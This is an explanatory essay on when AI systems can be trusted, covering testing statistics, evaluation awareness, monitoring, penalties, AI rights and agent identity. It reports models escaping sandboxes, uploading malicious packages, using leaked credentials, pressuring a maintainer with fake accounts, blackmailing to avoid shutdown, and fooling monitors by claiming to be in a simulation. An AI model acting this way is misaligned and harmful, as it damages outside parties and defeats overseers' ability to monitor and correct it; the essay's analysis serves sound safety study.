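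People often say they don't trust AI but rely on it anyway. Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, but 66% used AI regularly. Among employees who used it at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

The same contrast appears when money is at stake. Participants in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people (2.08 versus 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). But they let ChatGPT decide for them 38% of the time when the other player would know, and 41% of the time when the other player would not. They might find AI useful for making their own decisions even if they distrust it when it acts for someone else.

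A survey question about "AI systems" also covers many tasks. Someone may trust a chatbot to suggest a recipe but not to diagnose a lump, yet must give a single answer. That answer may reflect concerns about privacy, jobs or the companies involved, which matter little when the person just wants a recipe.

Checking also takes time. Suppose an AI system's summary of a report has a one in ten chance of containing an error that would take two hours to fix. An employee who relies on such summaries without checking them spends an average of 12 minutes per summary fixing errors. If checking takes 20 minutes, he saves time by skipping it, however little he trusts the system. Skipping it would be a bad choice if the error could harm a patient, or if someone else had to fix it.

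People can also cooperate with AI agents less than their stated trust would suggest. In a study by Wang and colleagues, participants said the helpful agents were more trustworthy than people, but cooperated with the agents less. They were describing how the agents would treat them, which has little to do with how they would treat the agents. A company that wants to know whether its staff rely too much on an AI system will learn more by adding known errors to the system's output and counting how many the staff catch than by asking them whether they trust it.

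## What does an AI system's good record show about its future behaviour?

A good record is strong evidence that the same version of an AI system will behave well in the same kind of situation, but much weaker evidence about a new version or a new kind of task. People can usually generalize further from a person's record. For example, parents who learn that a babysitter stayed awake at the last three houses will probably trust him at theirs.

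Parents can rely on a babysitter's record with other families because of four facts they seldom think about. The man who arrives is the same one who worked for those families. An evening with their child is much like an evening with somebody else's. His character has probably not changed since last month. And the parents know enough about people to guess which differences matter, so they would worry if he arrived drunk but not if he had a new haircut.

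### Is it still the same agent?

A company can replace the model behind a product overnight without changing the product's name. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much two versions can differ. Anthropic gave eight of its models a simulated hacking exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted targets, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. It also gave the models coding tasks that they couldn't finish without testing or breaking the limits of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

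| Model | Did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise | Tried to get out of the sandbox in the coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Nobody could have predicted the 82% for Mythos 5 from the other models' results. A good result on one task was also a poor predictor of the result on the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. The percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also does not trust the exact ranking.

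Small decisions in training can change how a model behaves. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one practised on impossible tasks that rewarded accepting failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, but the gap was within the usual variation and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it, and now thinks leaving out the practice was a mistake.

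Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still uses experience with earlier models as one reason to think that newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden faults. That is reasonable as a first guess, since the same company built them all, but the report also lists the possibility that a model's tendencies change suddenly with scale. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) has a similar worry about tests of whether models could help make biological weapons. Each new model does a little better than the last, and he is not convinced that the tests would give warning of a large jump.

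Even without an update, new instructions or tools can put a model in a situation where it has no record. A year of polite answers from a customer-service model doesn't show how it would use the power to issue refunds. Parents can guess how a reliable sitter would handle a new responsibility, but nobody has enough experience with a new model to do the same.

Copies of a model also tend to fail together. In one of the incidents Anthropic investigated, Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs. Suppose a business has 1,000 human clerks, 1% of whom would misread an unusual invoice. If each clerk receives one, about ten will get it wrong. Now suppose the business uses 1,000 copies of one model instead, and there is a 1% chance that the model misreads such invoices. Probably none of the copies will get it wrong, but if the model does have this fault, nearly all of them will.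 The average number of mistakes is the same, but the business may survive ten mistakes and not a thousand. However, once it finds the fault in one copy, it knows that the others have it too.

### What thousands of tests can show

Testers can give a model the same task thousands of times, which nobody could do with a babysitter. If the model fails with probability *p* each time and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

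*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a clean run of *n* trials would happen less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in a million uses |
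|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

By this standard, three good evenings are very weak evidence that a sitter is reliable. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate, so a sitter who fell asleep every other night could easily have had three good evenings in a row. The parents are reassured mainly because they already believe that most sitters stay awake. Someone testing an unfamiliar AI system has less prior knowledge to rely on and needs many more trials.

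The trials must also be independent. A tester who runs 20 scenarios 50 times each has 1,000 results, but if the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, those results provide little more evidence than 20 independent trials would. The upper bound is then about 14% instead of 0.3%.

Testers can also return a model to a particular moment and change one thing, which Anthropic calls resampling. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7 and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. With Mythos 5, clearer signs that its surroundings were real had little effect on its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. An employer can ask a babysitter what he would have done if the child had been crying, but can't rerun the evening to check.

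### When the tests leave something out

The rule of three applies only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.1%. If 1% of its real tasks are of a kind the tests never included, and it fails half of those, it will fail at least 0.5% of the time, five times the upper bound. Passing another 3,000 tests of the old kind would halve the bound without changing the real failure rate.

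Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional network. According to the instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python packages. It needed an email address to register, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

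Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this to be the model's belief, but later said it should not have made such a strong claim based on the model's own account. When the researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the environment was real. The model also noted several times that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned towards the answer that let it continue.

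The other models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. The model stopped when it realised its error, though in most reruns it carried on. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task. Anthropic found no attempt by any model to hide what it had done, and no goal beyond solving the exercise.

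Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Reviewing more runs at random would not have helped much. The three incidents it disclosed in July involved six of the roughly 141,000 runs it searched, so someone who read 1,000 of those at random would have had a 96% chance of missing all six.

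The failure rate of six in 141,000 is low mostly because the dangerous conditions rarely arose. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. A low average failure rate therefore gives little assurance about how a model will behave in unusual conditions.

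### Does a model behave differently when it suspects a test?

In the ten-round trust game, selfish trustees behave perfectly for six rounds, so a trustor learns nothing from those rounds about who is honest. Tests of an AI system have the same weakness if the system recognises them. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks nobody is testing it will pass every test it recognises, just as a model that always behaves well would.

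Evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it may be in a test, is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may have considered this without believing it, and even believing it would not prove that the model acted differently. A babysitter who suspects that there is a camera in the living room may behave just as he would have anyway.

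Even if suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour, enough tests might still expose misconduct. Suppose that suspicion always prevents misconduct, that 4% of tests raise no suspicion, and that the model misbehaves in a tenth of those. It would then fail 0.4% of all tests, and the chance of 1,000 clean results would be only about 2%. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and if it recognises every test, no number of them will catch it.

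One measure suggests that a model's awareness of being tested often changes its behaviour. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examine transcripts of behavioural audits, and had a judge score them. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the LessWrong post that reports these figures, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

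A model might behave better in a test because it expects someone to judge it, or worse because it thinks that nothing it does there can hurt anyone. Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise suggests the second. Whenever Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it had described the situation as at least partly fake. In 76% of those runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did serious harm only when they said that the environment was simulated, which it was. Tests like this could make a model look worse than it would be in real use.

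Excusing the models on those grounds would be too generous. Mythos 5 wrote that everything was simulated even when it was on the real internet uploading its package. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's incident and found that the model often attacked even where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models, and they advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

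There is also some evidence that models behave differently when given signs that they are being watched. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. AISI's December report found that models sometimes perform differently when a monitor is present, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

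The most direct way to find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test would be to run each task in two versions that differ only in how much they look like one. If the model cheats in 2% of the obvious tests and 10% of the others, its ordinary test results are too favourable. If it cheats in 2% of both, its awareness of being tested matters much less. The second version is hard to make convincing. In Anthropic's simulations, for example, a language model wrote the messages that were supposed to come from humans, and they sometimes read like a model's writing.

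### Public records of conduct

A buyer who can't run such tests can look for published results. An independent tester could put every company's models through the same 25 scenarios and publish how often each model cheated. Buyers would need a separate figure for each model, because one model's good reputation should not extend to everything its maker sells. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the company's own models ranged from 12% to 82%.

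A public tracker like this would avoid some of the problems of online ratings. On eBay, buyers kept quiet about bad sellers because they feared retaliation, whereas here one tester would measure all the models. Comparisons between models would probably be more reliable than the percentages themselves, which would depend on the choice of the 25 scenarios. If developers learned the scenarios, they could train their models to behave well in them without making the models more honest elsewhere.

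Disclosed incidents are another kind of public record, but a company that searches harder will find more of them. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have involved internet access, and found nothing else as serious. A competitor that never looked would have fewer incidents to disclose, so a customer should find out who looked and how before treating an absence of reported incidents as good news.

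### When does a clean record justify checking less?

Checking everything an AI system does can take as long as doing the work, so people who use one eventually have to decide what to stop checking. Some game theorists define trust as this decision. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) models a repeated game in which checking a partner's move lowers a player's payoff. A trusting player starts with tit-for-tat and checks every round. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, the player cooperates without checking in most rounds and checks in the rest, which are chosen at random. If a check reveals a defection, the player returns to tit-for-tat permanently.

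Perret and colleagues also include an exploiter, which cooperates until the other player starts to trust it and then always defects. They compare this to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. Suppose the trusting player checks each later round with probability *p*, and *m* rounds remain. The exploiter will get away with an average of

(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>)/*p*

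betrayals, including the one that a check finally catches. In a long game this is close to 1/*p*.

The table applies the formula to a game of 50 rounds. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round, betrayal earns 2, and mutual defection earns nothing. Each check reduces the checker's payoff by 0.25. An honest partner would earn 50, before subtracting for its own checks.

| Chance of a check once trust is established | Total cost of checking an honest partner | Average number of betrayals by an exploiter | Exploiter's average earnings |
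|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 25% | 3.7 | 4 | 11 |
| 4% | 1.2 | 21 | 46 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 38 | 78 |

Checking a quarter of the rounds saves about 70% of the cost and still leaves the exploiter far worse off than an honest partner. Cutting the checks from 4% to 1% saves only another 0.3 and makes betrayal profitable. In simulations where successful strategies spread, Perret and colleagues found that the trusting strategy did best in the prisoner's dilemma when checks had a moderate cost, even with exploiters present. Reducing the checks from 25% to 4% lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but raised it in games where betrayal was less tempting.

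Checking less has another advantage when partners make honest mistakes. Under tit-for-tat, one mistake can set off a long run of retaliation, while a player who didn't check keeps cooperating. People seem to use a similar strategy. Perret and colleagues cite a trust-game experiment in which participants checked less when they had to pay for the information, and even less in later rounds.

Random checks limit the number of failures but not the damage from each one. A business may be able to tolerate four wrong invoices but not one deleted customer database. If a check costs *k* and reliably prevents a loss of *L*, skipping it makes sense when the chance of failure is below *k*/*L*. By the rule of three, a clean record of *n* similar cases puts that chance below about 3/*n*, so *n* should be at least 3*L*/*k*. If checking an invoice costs $5 and missing an error costs $1,000, 600 clean invoices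 are enough. If the error would cost $100,000, the number rises to 60,000, and most businesses would do better to keep checking.

The calculation also assumes that checks work. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors would have caught the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor as well. It flagged about 50% when those claims were removed. If a monitor catches only half of the betrayals it examines, an exploiter gets away with about twice as many. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. In the weakest of its simulated sandboxes, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm,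 compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. The version tested lacked the model's usual safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of runs.

Checks must also be hard to predict. If a system can tell which of its actions someone will examine, a 25% chance of a check gives no more protection than no checks. A company can reduce this risk by choosing which actions to check at random after the work is finished.

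Users also depend on one another's checks. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a population of users and a population of AI developers, who can save money by making their systems less safe. When checking was easy, enough users kept checking that developers made safe systems. When it was harder, behaviour went in cycles. Users stopped checking because the systems were safe, developers began making them less safe, and users became careful again. When checking was harder still, most users eventually refused to use AI at all. Wide use of safe systems was stable only if checking was easy enough and the penalty for an unsafe system was greater than the cost of making it safe.

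Because copies of a model fail in the same ways, the businesses that use it can share the work of checking it. If 600 businesses use the same version for similar invoices and each checks one invoice, together they have as much evidence as a single business that checks 600. For this to work, they have to publish the failures they find and start counting again when the developer replaces the model.

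## Can the penalties and rewards that keep people honest work on AI systems?

Penalties and rewards can give the companies behind AI systems a reason to be careful, but there is little evidence that they would directly keep today's systems honest. A penalty deters someone if he cares about what he would lose and expects to lose it if he cheats but keep it if he is honest. A babysitter who steals a ring can lose his bookings, his references and his freedom. An AI agent that sends a traveller's rent to a swindler has no wages or freedom to lose, so the traveller bears the whole loss unless somebody else pays.

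The penalty could fall on the model, the developer that built it, or the deployer, meaning the person or firm that put it to work. The developer decides how to train and test the model, while the deployer decides which accounts the agent can reach and who checks its payments. Both can lose money and customers, but it is less clear what a model can lose.

### Does a model have anything to lose?

Rose exchanges caps honestly because she will benefit from the later rounds. A model usually owns nothing, and unless the deployer gives it a memory, it starts each conversation with no record of the last one. The same parameters will handle the next customer whether the model helped this one or cheated him. The model could still have a stake in the future if it had goals beyond the conversation, such as staying in use.

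Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall experiments from 2025 in which models from across the industry would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. The scenarios were artificial, and the models may not have cared about shutdown itself. They might have wanted to finish their task or have been imitating a familiar kind of story. But the prospect of shutdown led these models to behave worse, which is a reason to be cautious about using threats.

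When developers find misconduct, they usually retrain or replace the model rather than punish it. Punishment gives a thief a reason not to steal again but leaves his character as it was. Retraining changes the model's parameters, and with them what it tends to do, so it can work even on a model with no aversion to being retrained. However, the new behaviour may not carry over to situations unlike those in training. If a model has lasting goals, the possibility of losing them through retraining could also act as a threat, giving the model a reason to hide them.

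Penalties can also work by selection. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses "sanction" to mean any loss that monitors, developers or customers impose on a misaligned variant of an AI system, meaning one whose goals conflict with people's. Suppose such a variant spreads 10% faster than the others because it keeps more resources for itself. Retiring one copy in eleven each time it spreads would cancel that advantage even if the threat of retirement didn't change any copy's behavior, but someone would first have to find the misaligned copies.

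### Contracts and property for AIs

Lasting goals might make an AI harder to deter. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider a future AI whose goals differ somewhat from its owner's. The owner would prefer a model that shares its goals, so it has a strong reason to shut this one down or retrain it, and the law allows that. The AI can foresee this. Their model of the conflict has these payoffs, with the AI's first:

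| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently. For humans, that includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they form a prisoner's dilemma, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening to fine the AI changes nothing, because it already expects the worst that humans can do to it.

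A law against deleting AIs would help only in some cases. Suppose the law makes humans treat an AI better while they exploit its work, so that the AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to attacking, which would earn it 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which would earn them 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split would work, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. The AI could also doubt that humans would keep a law that costs them money.

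Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might provide a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power. Both sides would gain from each deal, and an attack would end all later deals. With the payoffs in the table, each side does best by staying peaceful toward a peaceful partner once future trade adds more than 2,000 to the 3,000 each gets from mutual peace. Attacking is still the best response to an attacker, so each side needs some confidence that the other will stay peaceful. If trade adds 3,000, the AI should stay peaceful only if it thinks humans are at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade adds 11,000, a 10% chance is enough.

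An AI with property would also have something to lose. Courts could fine it in proportion to the offence, or bar it from certain kinds of business, as they can bar a dishonest lawyer from practising. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs to invest in weapons or to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. They would base the penalty on how much the violation helped the AI gain power, since the violation may not have harmed anyone yet.

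Their argument concerns AIs that can resist human control but can't be sure of winning a conflict. They think today's systems are too weak to resist, but still favour granting the rights early. Doing so would be a costly signal that humans meant to cooperate, because they would give up some of what they could earn from complete control of these weak systems.

An obvious danger is that an AI could use its earnings to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model, such an AI would attack anyway if it had no rights, so at worst, rights would delay the conflict and make it more destructive. This reply depends on their assumption that humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI would have remained peaceful without rights, giving it property would create this danger without preventing an attack.

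Mohseni raises a different objection, that peaceful trade could still leave people worse off than they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them resources only in exchange for what they supply. If it could produce 70% as much without them, it would give up at most 30% of the resources to keep their help, and if it could produce 90% as much, at most 10%. People who need 20% to live as well as they did before AI might get that in the first case but not in the second. They could demand more if they could do the AI enough damage, but Mohseni expects that threat to shrink as AI becomes more capable.

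Salib and Goldstein expect human work to keep its value for longer. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might pay them to maintain its computers so that it could do more valuable work itself. But Salib and Goldstein accept that this arrangement could fail if people and AIs needed the same scarce resource, such as energy, because feeding and housing people might then cost the AI more than their work was worth.

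### Making a deal with an AI

Some researchers want to make deals with misaligned AIs before AIs become powerful enough to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying such an AI to help prevent takeovers by its successors. The AI might reveal its hidden goals, report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research. Because an AI can't enforce a contract in court, the developer would donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. An AI that is too weak to take over, and expects a successor with different goals to replace it, may have no better option than to accept a deal.

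The AI would have to trust people, and it would be in a worse position than most people who have to trust someone. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that an AI is very vulnerable to deception because people control so much of what it knows. It may be unable to tell a real offer from a test. Suppose it values what it would give up at 10 and thinks there is a one in five chance that people will keep their promise. They would have to offer it something it values at more than 50, and an extremely generous offer might look like a trick.

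People would also have trouble checking whether the AI kept its side of the deal. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* rates deals to buy evidence of misalignment that people can verify immediately as the most promising. A promise not to attempt a takeover is much harder to verify. A model may pursue different goals in different conversations, so a promise in one may have little effect on its behavior in the next. And a company may not have the authority to offer what the AI wants, such as a share of resources in the distant future.

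Paying for confessions could encourage false ones. Redwood Research notes that a model might offer a deal even if it had done nothing wrong, and suggests paying only if the model was scheming and could help. Developers could learn something from small deals that both sides can fulfill at once. If a model reveals a flaw, and engineers can confirm it and pay the model the same day, neither side has to trust the other for long.

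### Giving companies a reason to be careful

Developers have a stake in the future even if their models don't. If a model betrays customers and they leave, its developer loses money. A customer who relies on this incentive has what Toshio Yamagishi calls assurance, even if she doesn't think the model is honest.

In the model by Bashir and colleagues, customers and regulators can reinforce each other. Suppose a developer earns 10 per round from each customer, and safety costs it 2. An unsafe developer pays a penalty of 1 in each round that a customer uses its system. Over ten rounds, a safe developer averages 8 per round. An unsafe one averages 9 from customers who never check, but only 0.9 from those who check and leave after the first round. Safety is therefore more profitable if at least one customer in eight checks. But customers tend to stop checking once systems are safe. A penalty above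 2 would make safety more profitable even if nobody checked, as long as the regulator caught every unsafe developer.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, it would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* But if a company of this size sees only a one in ten chance of paying the maximum, the fine gives it reason to spend at most 0.3% of its turnover on avoiding it.

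Losing access to the European market could hurt a company more than a fine. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce risks, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The office prefers to start with technical discussions. People can report problems through a confidential channel for whistleblowers or a form for public complaints, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Reports from employees could make an unsafe company much more likely to be caught.

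The first major test of these powers may be the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests and attacked outside organisations. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) said on 6 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

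It is unclear whether the law covers these incidents. Bertuzzi (2026) had already raised this question in October, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*. The AI Act exempts research, and the models were being tested when they attacked. Sources told Bloomberg that the companies could still have failed to assess the risks properly, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures. If it doesn't, a developer could face a smaller penalty for an attack during testing than for the same attack by a model already on sale.

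Businesses that deploy AI agents need a reason to be careful too. A developer can't stop a business from giving an agent unlimited access to its bank account. If the developer had to pay for every resulting loss, the business would have little reason to limit that access. If the business had to pay for everything, the developer would have less reason to fix a fault that only it could find. Splitting the losses by what each could have prevented gives both a reason to act, but a court would have to work out what went wrong.

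### When a company's stake is not enough

When one AI system fails, customers may not know which company to blame, or may conclude that no AI system is safe. Suppose an incident costs five equally large developers a total of €10 billion in lost sales. The developer that caused it loses only €2 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent another incident, but the other four have a reason to watch it more closely. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how American nuclear companies responded this way after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because another accident at any of them could have threatened the whole industry.

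Penalties for developers also work less well when anyone can download a model's weights, or parameters. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, correct faults and withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer can't take them back or stop someone from training them to ignore safety rules. A regulator could penalise the developer for releasing the model carelessly, but to penalise someone who misused it, the regulator would have to find them, and they might not have the money to pay for the damage.

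Even a rich company can't pay for every possible disaster. Suppose a company worth €10 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing €500 billion of damage. The average damage is €500 million a year, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its average loss is €10 million a year. If it cares only about money, it won't spend €20 million a year to remove the risk.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) addresses this problem by proposing extra damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. If a company's systems caused such a harm once every ten years on average, and 100 of them for every catastrophe, damages of €5 billion for each would cost the company an average of €500 million a year, and it could afford to pay at least the first award.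 This works only if the smaller harms come before the catastrophe and a court can estimate how close each came to being one.

### Names and records for AI agents

Courts and customers can penalise a company only if they know its agent was responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent creates 17 copies of itself, which work with other companies' models and a group of small open-source agents. Together, they connect the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, the small agents no longer exist, and nobody will say who was running the one that approved the connection.

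To hold a person responsible for what an AI agent did, investigators have to connect the agent to its owner. Penalising the AI itself is harder, because they also have to know which copies and models were pursuing the same goal. Fining one agent will not deter another that doesn't care about the first one's money.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, that people would own and AIs would run. It could make a contract or spend money only with a digital certificate, which would let anyone harmed trace the owners. The AIs in charge would have a reason to share the certificate only with AIs that had the same goals, since others could waste the company's money. A-corps that shared it with the wrong AIs would tend to go out of business, so those that survived should have fairly stable goals and respond to fines.

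Tracing the owners would be useful whatever AIs are like, but fines would influence the AIs in charge only if they had lasting goals that money could help them achieve. An A-corp could also be too poor to pay. An owner might start one with $1,000, let it cause $1 million of damage, then close it and start another. The law could require each A-corp to have insurance, or make owners pay for harm they could have prevented.

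Other systems give an agent a name that strangers can look up. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggest identifiers that would help users check a system's safety certificates and help investigators find the right person after an incident. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets an online shop verify an agent's digital signature. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in 2025, adds a public registry where clients can post feedback about agents.

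Reputation records for AI agents have to meet the same conditions as human reputations: a lasting name, accurate reports, people who act on them, and a strong deterrent to starting again under a new name. An agent's name can stay the same while everything behind it changes. Its owner can switch to another model overnight or, under ERC-8004, transfer the agent's identifier to someone else. A good record is therefore much more useful if it also shows who owned the agent and which model version it was running at the time.

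Reports about agents are easy to fake, because one owner can create thousands of false clients to praise his agent or criticise a competitor's. A registry could accept reports only from clients who had paid for a service, but an owner could still use his false clients to pay himself. Shops should give more weight to reports from clients they have reason to trust. Making sure that shops act on the reports is easier, since their software can look up every agent and refuse those with bad records.

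An owner whose agent is caught cheating can easily start again if a new identifier costs a few cents. A registry could ask for a deposit large enough to make cheating unprofitable, which the owner would lose if the agent cheated. Honest newcomers would also have to pay the deposit, but they would get it back.

The deposit gives the owner a reason to choose a reliable agent and keep checking it, even if the agent has no interest in money. The record can protect strangers even if neither the owner nor the agent cares about it, because a shop can avoid some losses by turning away agents with bad records, just as a driver who reads about a car's faulty brakes can buy a different car.
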